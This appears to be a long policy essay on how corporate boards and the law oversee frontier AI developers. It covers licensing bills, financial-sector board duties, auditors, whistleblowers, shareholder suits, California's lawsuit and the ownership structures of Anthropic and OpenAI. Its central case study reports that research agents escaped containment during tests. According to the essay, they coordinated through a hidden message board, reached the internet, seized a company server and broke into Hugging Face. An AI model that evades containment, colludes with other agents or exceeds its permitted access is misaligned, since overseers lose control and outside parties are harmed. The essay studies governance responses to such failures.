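Even under MONITOR's licensing rules, a chief executive could submit a model for approval without consulting the directors, weaken the company's internal safeguards, or start a risky experiment that never leads to a release. Directors might also relax once a regulator was checking the models, assuming that an approved model must be safe. Boeing's board had no safety committee before the 737 MAX crashes, even though the company's aircraft needed government certification.

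The AI Kill Switch Act shows how such a law can miss decisions made inside a company. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful AI systems to be slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

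One proposal would change who sits on the board and what its members hear. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill, would reserve board seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that each company would also have an independent chief safety officer answering to the board, and that executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. The government would still decide whether a high-risk system could be released.

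Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so some version of these ideas is more likely to become law. But President Trump, who has resisted rules that might slow the industry, could veto a bill.

### The White House commitments

In September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, as did Elon Musk for xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

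An auditor can strengthen a board or bypass it, depending on whom the auditor reports to. Reporting to a committee of directors gives the committee a source of information that managers do not control, whereas if the auditor reports to the chief executive, the directors may see only a summary. A promise to hire auditors does not settle whom they will report to, and a chief executive who signs one has an obvious interest in that choice.

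The administration's Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The government has also taken on part of the release decision without a statute. An executive order of 2 June set up what *AI Legislative Status*, a summary by the law firm Buchanan, calls a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If so, officials may already be examining some models more closely than the companies' directors do.

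### What stronger wording looks like

The EU has written a much firmer rule for boards in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the risk that their computer systems fail or come under attack. Article 5 provides that a firm's management body must "define, approve, oversee and be responsible for" its arrangements for managing that risk. The management body must also:

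- bear the ultimate responsibility for managing the risk;
- approve the firm's strategy for digital resilience and set how much risk it will tolerate;
- approve the plans for keeping the business running and recovering after a failure, and review them periodically;
- approve its policy on using outside technology suppliers;
- set the budget for this work and review it.

The members of the management body must also keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. National authorities can penalise them personally for breaches, subject to national law.

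Measure 8.1 presumes that signatories comply if they give oversight to a suitable body. Article 5 allows no substitute for the management body and requires it to approve particular documents. If a similar rule governed AI developers, OpenAI's board would have to approve the Preparedness Framework and decide how much catastrophic risk the company may accept. It could not let the chief executive or a designee approve changes to the framework. Microsoft's directors would have to do more than oversee responsible AI in general.

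The financial rule gives these duties to the "management body" without specifying its supervisory side, so in a company with two boards the duties can fall to the executives. The code avoids this weakness by referring to supervision. A version for AI would need to combine that reference with the financial rule's list of things to approve.

Such a rule would still not reserve decisions on individual releases for the board. Article 5 requires a bank's directors to approve its policy on suppliers but not to vote on each contract, and an AI company's directors could likewise approve a framework and leave every release under it to managers. A legislature that wanted directors to decide on releases would have to add a provision, for example that no developer may publish the weights of a model past a stated capability threshold unless its outside directors have approved. The legislature would still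 have to settle who judges whether a model is past the threshold. The provision would also fit OpenAI awkwardly, because the committee that can halt a release there belongs to the Foundation.

The *Cyber Governance Code of Practice*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), sets out how boards should govern the risk of cyberattacks. It calls for formal reporting to the board at least quarterly, with agreed tolerances for each measure, according to the UK government's comparison of the code with international principles. Although the code is voluntary, it specifies which tasks belong to directors. The framework provisions in California's and New York's binding AI rules do not specify whether the board has any role.

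## What reaches the board and what does not

Directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers. Even if a law required them to vote on every dangerous release, they would still need someone to tell them that a test had gone wrong months earlier. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best public example of how such news reaches directors or fails to reach them. The company had a board committee with express powers over safety, and some of the company's staff saw the trouble about six weeks before the break-in.

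### Who knew before the break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in closed computer environments, and in many cases it meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared file store. The store gradually became what OpenAI calls a message board. OpenAI's August technical report gives the fullest account of who noticed this.

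| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team sees both |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents using the message board during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared server, and rebuild it | The leaders of the response are unaware of the message board |
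| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI's account of the restart names nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI does not notice |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, traces the break-in to its own agents and announces this | Security staff, then executives, Hugging Face and the public |

The news got lost among the security staff, well below the directors. The staff who responded on 27 June had connected their alert to the message board, but about a week later the leaders of the response did not know that it existed. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It took OpenAI three more days to find evidence that the intruder was its own models.

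Metz and Stone reported in Bloomberg that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet. One team did know, but it may not have had the authority to stop anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, goes further and concludes that staff decided more than once not to interfere, halt work or pass the information up. The advice of 27 June fits that conclusion. For late May, however, OpenAI's account records only that a team observed the activity, not what it decided or whom it told.

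OpenAI accepts some of the blame. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

Two employees had already emailed top executives a related warning months before the incident, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep releases on time, and the employees said that no new precautions followed. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. OpenAI responded that it takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

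The employees had identified a real weakness. OpenAI has tools that flag signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the version of these tools it was using in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Employees also told Frenkel and colleagues that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many day-to-day security decisions. They said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Altman sits on the board, but if the employees are right, the other directors could not rely on hearing about failed tests through him.

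### What the committee knew

It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard of any of these events before July. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether managers had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models, and no later disclosure appears to have settled the question.

OpenAI's public statements about the committee's role concern the period after the break-in. In its announcement of 21 July and later updates, OpenAI (2026) described a review under the committee's oversight and regular briefings for the committee on new security controls. The August report's long list of events before and during the break-in does not mention directors. This is weak evidence that they were not briefed, because the list covers technical events and would probably omit a briefing even if one took place.

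If nobody told OpenAI's committee about the warning, the directors who could demand safeguards had no chance to do so. If somebody did, those directors let the tests continue after a warning that a court might treat as a red flag.

The outside investigation could not fill the gap. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, provided three investigators, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did and why. It found no fault with OpenAI's redactions, apart from any it expressly noted. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which excludes the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June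 and the response of 5 and 6 July.

In a letter to OpenAI that September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) suggested that the company might have limited the audit by dictating its terms. One week was a defensible scope for studying how the agents broke in, but far too short for studying how the company handled its warnings. The committee could commission a second investigation that starts in May and includes interviews with managers. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested the models "without proper oversight" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), and the lawsuit may reveal internal records.

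### Decisions that a release rule would miss

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so even a rule that sent every release to the full board would have left the directors out of this case. The important decisions were which safeguards to switch off for a test, whether to monitor the agents, whether to carry on after the first warnings, and how soon to restart.

Not For Private Gain argues that these are exactly the safety and security decisions the nonprofit kept control over in the restructuring. That may be true, although the scope of the committee's approval right is unclear. Even a very broad right would have been little use if nobody brought the decisions to the committee.

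A capability threshold also works poorly for tests of dangerous abilities. A company runs these tests partly to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, so harm can occur before anyone has classified the model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar weakness. It allows OpenAI to assess risks throughout a model's life, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that the framework applies largely to models the company offers to others. The older Preparedness Framework does cover models in internal use.

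The imaginary company Larkmoor's schedule would have done better, at least on paper. Larkmoor's safety committee sets the conditions for tests with the safeguards off, so it could have insisted on monitoring. The company's rule on restarts, if applied to the tests at OpenAI, would have required three outside directors to agree before work resumed on 7 July.

The directors would probably have agreed. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, so they would have told the directors that agents had taken over a server and that engineers had removed the fault and rebuilt the server. A vote based on that account would have caused a delay and required three signatures without adding much judgement.

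The restart rule therefore needs a companion: a short list of events that staff must report to the committee whether or not they understand them. For a company like OpenAI, the list might include:

- an agent reaches the internet without permission;
- agents that should be separate communicate with one another;
- an agent gains control of a company system;
- a test of dangerous abilities runs without the usual monitoring.

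Under such a rule, the team that saw the message board in May could have reported it without understanding why it mattered. The last item would have gone to the committee even if every agent had behaved perfectly.

OpenAI is building something similar for its staff. In its August report, it promises escalation triggers based on the severity of behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around restrictions. It also promises to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it. The published plan assigns these tasks to security, safety and other response teams, but does not specify which events, if any, must be reported to the directors.

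### Risk officers and internal auditors

The two employees took their concern to executives who also wanted the models released on time. A chief risk officer who runs neither research nor products would have been a better person to tell, because that officer would not miss a target by stopping a test. The EU's code of practice includes such a role. To be useful to directors, the officer needs to meet with them regularly without the chief executive, and needs the same protection against dismissal as Larkmoor's head of safety.

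In the Hugging Face case, people close to the models saw the problem, but they seem to have lacked a reliable way to report it to someone who could stop the test. Moving risk specialists between teams does not create one. There is still a fair argument for moving them when the question is who should analyse the risk. Specialists who join the teams that build the models are closer to the engineering. After OpenAI reportedly split up its team on catastrophic risks, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also noted that a central team can become a place where a company files warnings without acting on them.

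Internal auditors check whether the company's controls work, including those of the risk officer. They are employees, but they report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, and do not make the decisions they examine. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed this arrangement in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), arguing that auditors could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

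An auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 could have picked ten tests of dangerous abilities, asked which monitoring tools the company claimed to use, and checked whether those tools were running. This is ordinary audit work that doesn't require predicting how agents will behave, and it could have exposed the gap that the two employees had complained about.

An annual audit could easily have missed the whole episode, because only about six and a half weeks passed between the agents' reaching the internet in May and the first intrusion into Hugging Face. Auditors who do not understand the systems may also check only that a document exists. Audits are best at finding lasting weaknesses, such as missing monitors, while sudden events need the kind of automatic report described above.

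### Staff who go to the directors

Employees can also write to the directors themselves, and staff at AI companies have been asking for a safe way to do so for years. In 2024, current and former employees published an open letter asking the companies for an anonymous process for raising concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces the letter.

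One of the cases behind that demand was that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had shared a memo about the company's security with members of its board. He said OpenAI cited the memo as the reason it fired him rather than warning him. According to *OpenAI #8*, a commentary from that year, the main official reason was that he had leaked information in a different document he had shared with outside researchers.

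A similar dispute followed the Hugging Face investigation. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

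On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, honour its promise to embed outside auditors, and protect open discussion of safety. They feared the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

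The accounts of the dismissals conflict:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
- Wang said that the stated reason was opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni claimed that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.
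- OpenAI said that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns.

OpenAI has not disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information. But people who investigate an incident handle a lot of it, so managers who want to remove a critic can easily find a pretext.

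The committee is better placed to judge because it can demand the evidence privately. A company could require its safety committee to consent before managers dismiss anyone who has recently reported a danger to directors or investigated a serious incident. The company could still dismiss people for misconduct, but the managers whom an investigation might embarrass would not decide alone. Without a protection like this, the next employee who sees something like the message board may hesitate to write to a director.

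California's SB 53 helps only a little in getting risk information to the board. An email to an executive might never enter the anonymous reporting system that the law requires. The quarterly reports to directors could come too late, since the agents reached the internet, took over a server and broke into another company within seven weeks.

### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI has less leverage over outside evaluators than over employees, since it can end their contracts but not their careers. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements that let four organisations work inside it. Mowshowitz gives the main terms.

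| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than METR had proposed; the two have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring |
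| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of how well its models behave | Six weeks at first; it may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The models' internal workings | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of that pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to some staff, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also see the terms as a retreat. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they fulfil its commitments under the White House accord.

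Apollo's work comes closest to what the committee needed in June, because it includes looking for attempts by models to undermine controls during internal use. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Facts such as what a team saw in May, and whom it told, tend to emerge from these conversations. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so directors would at least know where to ask questions.

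Transluce's restriction matters for a similar reason, since the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal-only. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep such findings from the public and its competitors, but those reasons do not apply to its directors. OpenAI could instruct every evaluator to send the committee a complete report on the same day managers receive one. This would take almost no extra work, and managers could no longer decide which findings reach the committee.

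### Whether part-time directors could have helped

Even with all this information, directors might be the wrong people to act on it. They work part-time, and most have never trained a model. Agents also move much faster than committees. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours. If OpenAI's specialists saw the message board and did not grasp its importance, a director with a two-page summary would be unlikely to do better.

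The point about speed is correct for emergencies. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it wants software to eventually shut down the activity in the worst cases without human help.

But OpenAI had ample time to hold a telephone meeting of directors before making the decisions that led to the break-in. It had about six weeks after the May sighting to change how it ran the tests, and ten days between the advice of 27 June and the restart. After the incident, the company held back its largest training run until 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain, a far longer delay than a few days' wait in early July would have been.

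A stronger objection is that directors know too little. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano give OpenAI's committee more technical expertise than most boards have, but two part-time experts cannot read every incident report. But many of the useful questions in June did not require expertise. Any director could have asked whether the monitors were running, who had the authority to stop the test, and whether any staff had objected to it. Directors also did not need to know how an agent escaped to ask why the company restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server.

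Directors also have different incentives from the executives who answered the two employees. Those executives had release dates to meet, whereas the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety. Delaying a release so that the company can monitor its tests properly is partly a technical decision, but also a choice between safety and money. That choice is the best reason to involve directors, even if managers understand the models better.

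None of this would have guaranteed a different result. The alert of 27 June could have looked like one of many, and directors who receive every alert will soon stop reading them. OpenAI's plan to bring its scattered incident response under one protocol may do more to prevent a repeat than any report to the board. The committee would still benefit from two or three full-time engineers of its own, with access to the incident records and no product work. Such engineers could have read the alert of 27 June alongside whatever the team had written down in May.

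## Who can hold the board to its duty

Suppose an AI company's directors learn that its agents keep escaping from their test environments, leave the matter to the chief executive and never ask about it again. They have probably breached their duty of oversight, but somebody has to enforce that duty. Stockholders can sue the directors, public officials can sue the company, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. Most people a catastrophe would kill or injure belong to none of these groups.

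### What a stockholder has to prove

Delaware law treats neglect by directors as a wrong to the company, so the claim belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, and few boards sue their own members. A stockholder may therefore sue the directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company.

Before suing, the stockholder must either demand that the board bring the claim itself or explain in detail why a demand would be futile. Making the demand is usually a mistake, because the stockholder then concedes that the directors were able to consider it fairly, and a court will normally respect their refusal.

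The stockholder must show futility director by director, under a test the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in a 2021 case about Facebook. A director cannot judge the claim fairly if they gained a material personal benefit from the misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depend on someone in either position. The suit can go ahead if this is true of at least half the board.

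Anthropic has seven directors, so a stockholder would need to disqualify four. An oversight claim also requires bad faith, so unless the directors depend on the chief executive in some way, the stockholder must set out specific facts about what four of them each knew and chose to ignore. The stockholder must do this before gaining the right to question witnesses or demand the company's emails.

Under *Grimes*, a stockholder can bring an abdication claim directly, so the demand requirement does not apply. But a board has not abdicated if it leaves release decisions to a chief executive whom it can overrule.

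A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must also have owned shares when the wrong happened, so people who first bought Anthropic's shares on the stock market in November 2026 generally can't sue this way over anything its board did before then.

### Access to company records

Stockholders usually get their facts by inspecting company records. Section 220 of the General Corporation Law gives them the right to do this for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The Blue Bell stockholder used this right to obtain the minutes, which never mentioned the positive listeria tests.

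In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right in a law known as SB 21. Courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' and managers' emails. The amended section limits most requests to a list of formal documents, including:

- the charter and bylaws;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action they took;
- materials that directors received in connection with those actions;
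- directors' and officers' questionnaires about their independence;
- contracts with stockholders under section 122(18).

This change only modestly weakens a claim that the board had no reporting system. If directors never discussed dangerous models, their minutes will not mention them, and the stockholder can point to the gap. The change does more damage to a claim that directors ignored a red flag, because people often give warnings by email or in conversation. The list does not include, for example, the messages in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about unmonitored tests.

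A court may order a company to produce other specific records, but only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. Stockholders will find that hard to prove about emails they have never seen.

The wording on directors' materials leaves another gap, because a company could argue that a safety briefing falls outside the list of records stockholders can ask to see if the directors heard it and took no action. Requiring the board to vote on each release has the side benefit of creating a record that is on the list.

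In *Rutledge v. Clearway* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the parts of SB 21 that protect certain deals between a company and its insiders. The challenge did not concern the law's limits on records, which remain in force. The protections have little bearing on a dangerous release, because it is not a deal with an insider.

### Why the victims cannot bring this claim

Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, so a stranger injured by a model cannot sue them for failing to oversee it. One justification is that directors who owed enforceable duties to everyone their company might affect would face endless conflicting claims. That concern is reasonable when a company closes a factory, but less persuasive when the company's decisions could kill the people who have no claim.

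Victims can still sue the company for negligence or under other laws. OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, delusions or violent crimes (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Courts in cases like these decide whether the company caused harm, and they can do so without establishing which decisions the board should have made.

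Victims could benefit indirectly from the directors' duties if a disaster bankrupted the company. A trustee acting for its creditors could sue the directors, much as the representative of the bankrupt drug company Teligent did, and victims with claims against the company would share in the proceeds. Those proceeds would be small compared with the harm. Boeing's $237.5 million settlement, which insurers paid, would cover about 0.1% of the harm in the smaller of the two imaginary attacks.

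### What public benefit status adds

The directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to balance profit against the public interest, and only stockholders can sue to enforce it. Under section 367 of the General Corporation Law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

Anthropic's stock market listing therefore made the duty much easier to enforce. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that value, a 2% holding would cost about $22 billion, whereas a group could now qualify with $2 million, enough to buy about 18,000 shares at the first day's opening price. The 2% rule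 still applies to OpenAI while its shares are unlisted.

A plaintiff who qualifies to sue still has a weak claim, because an informed decision by directors without conflicts of interest almost always meets the balancing duty. If the directors have no conflict, the statute also does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith under a charter clause that protects them from damages, unless the charter says otherwise. The plaintiff could ask a court to stop a decision but would probably get no money from the directors.

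Public benefit corporation status does more to protect cautious directors than to restrain careless ones. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. In his view, even directors who thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to own Twitter would have breached their duties by refusing a bid so far above the company's value. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused it. By the same logic, they can turn down the profit from a dangerous model without much fear of their stockholders.

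Delaware's public benefit statute gives the state's attorney general no express power to enforce the board's duty to balance interests. The attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, but that would end the company rather than correct a decision about a model. OpenAI is unusual because its nonprofit parent puts it under the supervision of two attorneys general, with whom it reached an agreement in 2025.

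### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants. It makes two legal claims:

- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models.
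- OpenAI's development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning that they endanger a considerable number of people.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its security could not contain the models. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks.

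Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a violation. The profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI did not sell the research models that caused the trouble. The orders to change OpenAI's practices are likely to matter most.

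OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. But the complaint, on which no court has ruled, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

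Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The phrase also appears in the law on directors' oversight, but the suit does not rest on that law. The statutes in the complaint's heading concern business practices and nuisance, and the named defendants are organisations. Bonta does not need to prove that any director acted in bad faith or even knew about the tests.

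This makes the case easier to win than a derivative suit, and it lets an official act for people who own no shares. But winning it would not establish which decisions OpenAI's directors should have made. Unless the court's orders covered governance, the company could comply by improving its security and leave the same managers in charge of restarting tests.

The case could still help stockholders. Evidence from a trial might give them the specific facts about directors that they can no longer readily get through section 220. A finding that OpenAI broke the law would also weaken the defence that its board merely took a business risk.

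Fifteen other states have demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a separate consumer case in June, Florida sued Sam Altman as well as the company. Officials can therefore sue individuals, although Florida claims that OpenAI released a product it knew could harm consumers, not that its board failed to supervise Altman.

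### Who controls Anthropic's board

Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, but someone who can replace the directors can act sooner. At Anthropic, two groups share that power. The company's October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of shares, and the table shows how they affect control of the board.

| Group | Its power | How others can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | The founders and other voters can dissolve it |
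| The seven founders | One share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the other three directors | The trust's four directors can outvote the other three on the board |
| Public stockholders | The remaining 49.9% on those matters | The founders can outvote them |
| Other employees | Votes on a few special matters | They cannot act alone, and their voting shares end when the founders' share does |

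The trust has five trustees, who hold no equity in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the directors it elects can. Those directors can also vote to stop a release. On paper, this is a stronger check than most companies have, because four directors were elected by people who make no money from the model.

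The founders' share was added after the first draft of the prospectus, which left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *What Anthropic’s Seven S-1 Drafts Show* (2026). Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides. If they cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The share has no expiry date, but if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, the company will cancel it after a 450-day transition.

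Dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus on the blog thezvi, concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

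Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of further tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and neutralise its control. They would have money at stake. NPR puts each founder's holding at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people.

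This is less likely than you would expect from the sums, because the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and any one of them can save the trust by refusing consent. A vote would also take time, during which the directors could keep the model off the market. The greater danger may be that trustees who know they can be overruled choose directors who will avoid conflict.

The trustees also have to be able to recognise a dangerous decision. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and in July they added Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee has a similar profile. Its members, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.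 Neither works for Anthropic, which is an advantage, but someone would have to explain the technical evidence to them.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, whereas Anthropic's founders must agree among themselves. If Musk wanted to release a dangerous model, directors who tried to stop him would be opposing the person who controls their seats.

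Stockholders may also find it harder to sue SpaceX's directors. The company moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas now lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, for investors who want to bring a derivative suit. At the offering price, which valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake would cost about $53 billion.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

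Under Delaware law, no power belongs more clearly to the board than choosing the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and nobody seriously disputed their authority to do so. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business and had no duty to increase investors' profits.

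Altman returned within five days. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the board faced pressure from OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, from venture capital firms, and from employees, many of whom held valuable equity. About 700 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, lost their seats.

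The directors had legal control of the company, but it depended on researchers who could resign and on money and computing power that came largely from Microsoft. The directors also gave the staff little reason to support them, because they never explained publicly what Altman had been less than candid about.

The evidence is mixed on whether the dismissal was a safety decision that investors reversed. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, legal scholars Fried and Reiter's summary of their own paper, describes the dismissal as "apparently in part" about safety. In 2024, a law firm's review for the next board found that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

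OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors, then let people those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. Critics usually worry that such guardians will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much and damage their own mission. Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, responded by giving the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream.

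The two cases show that a board's decision can fail even after the board has voted for it, if the people the board depends on refuse to accept it. But two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and a dispute over where to sell ice cream has little in common with a decision about a bioweapon risk.

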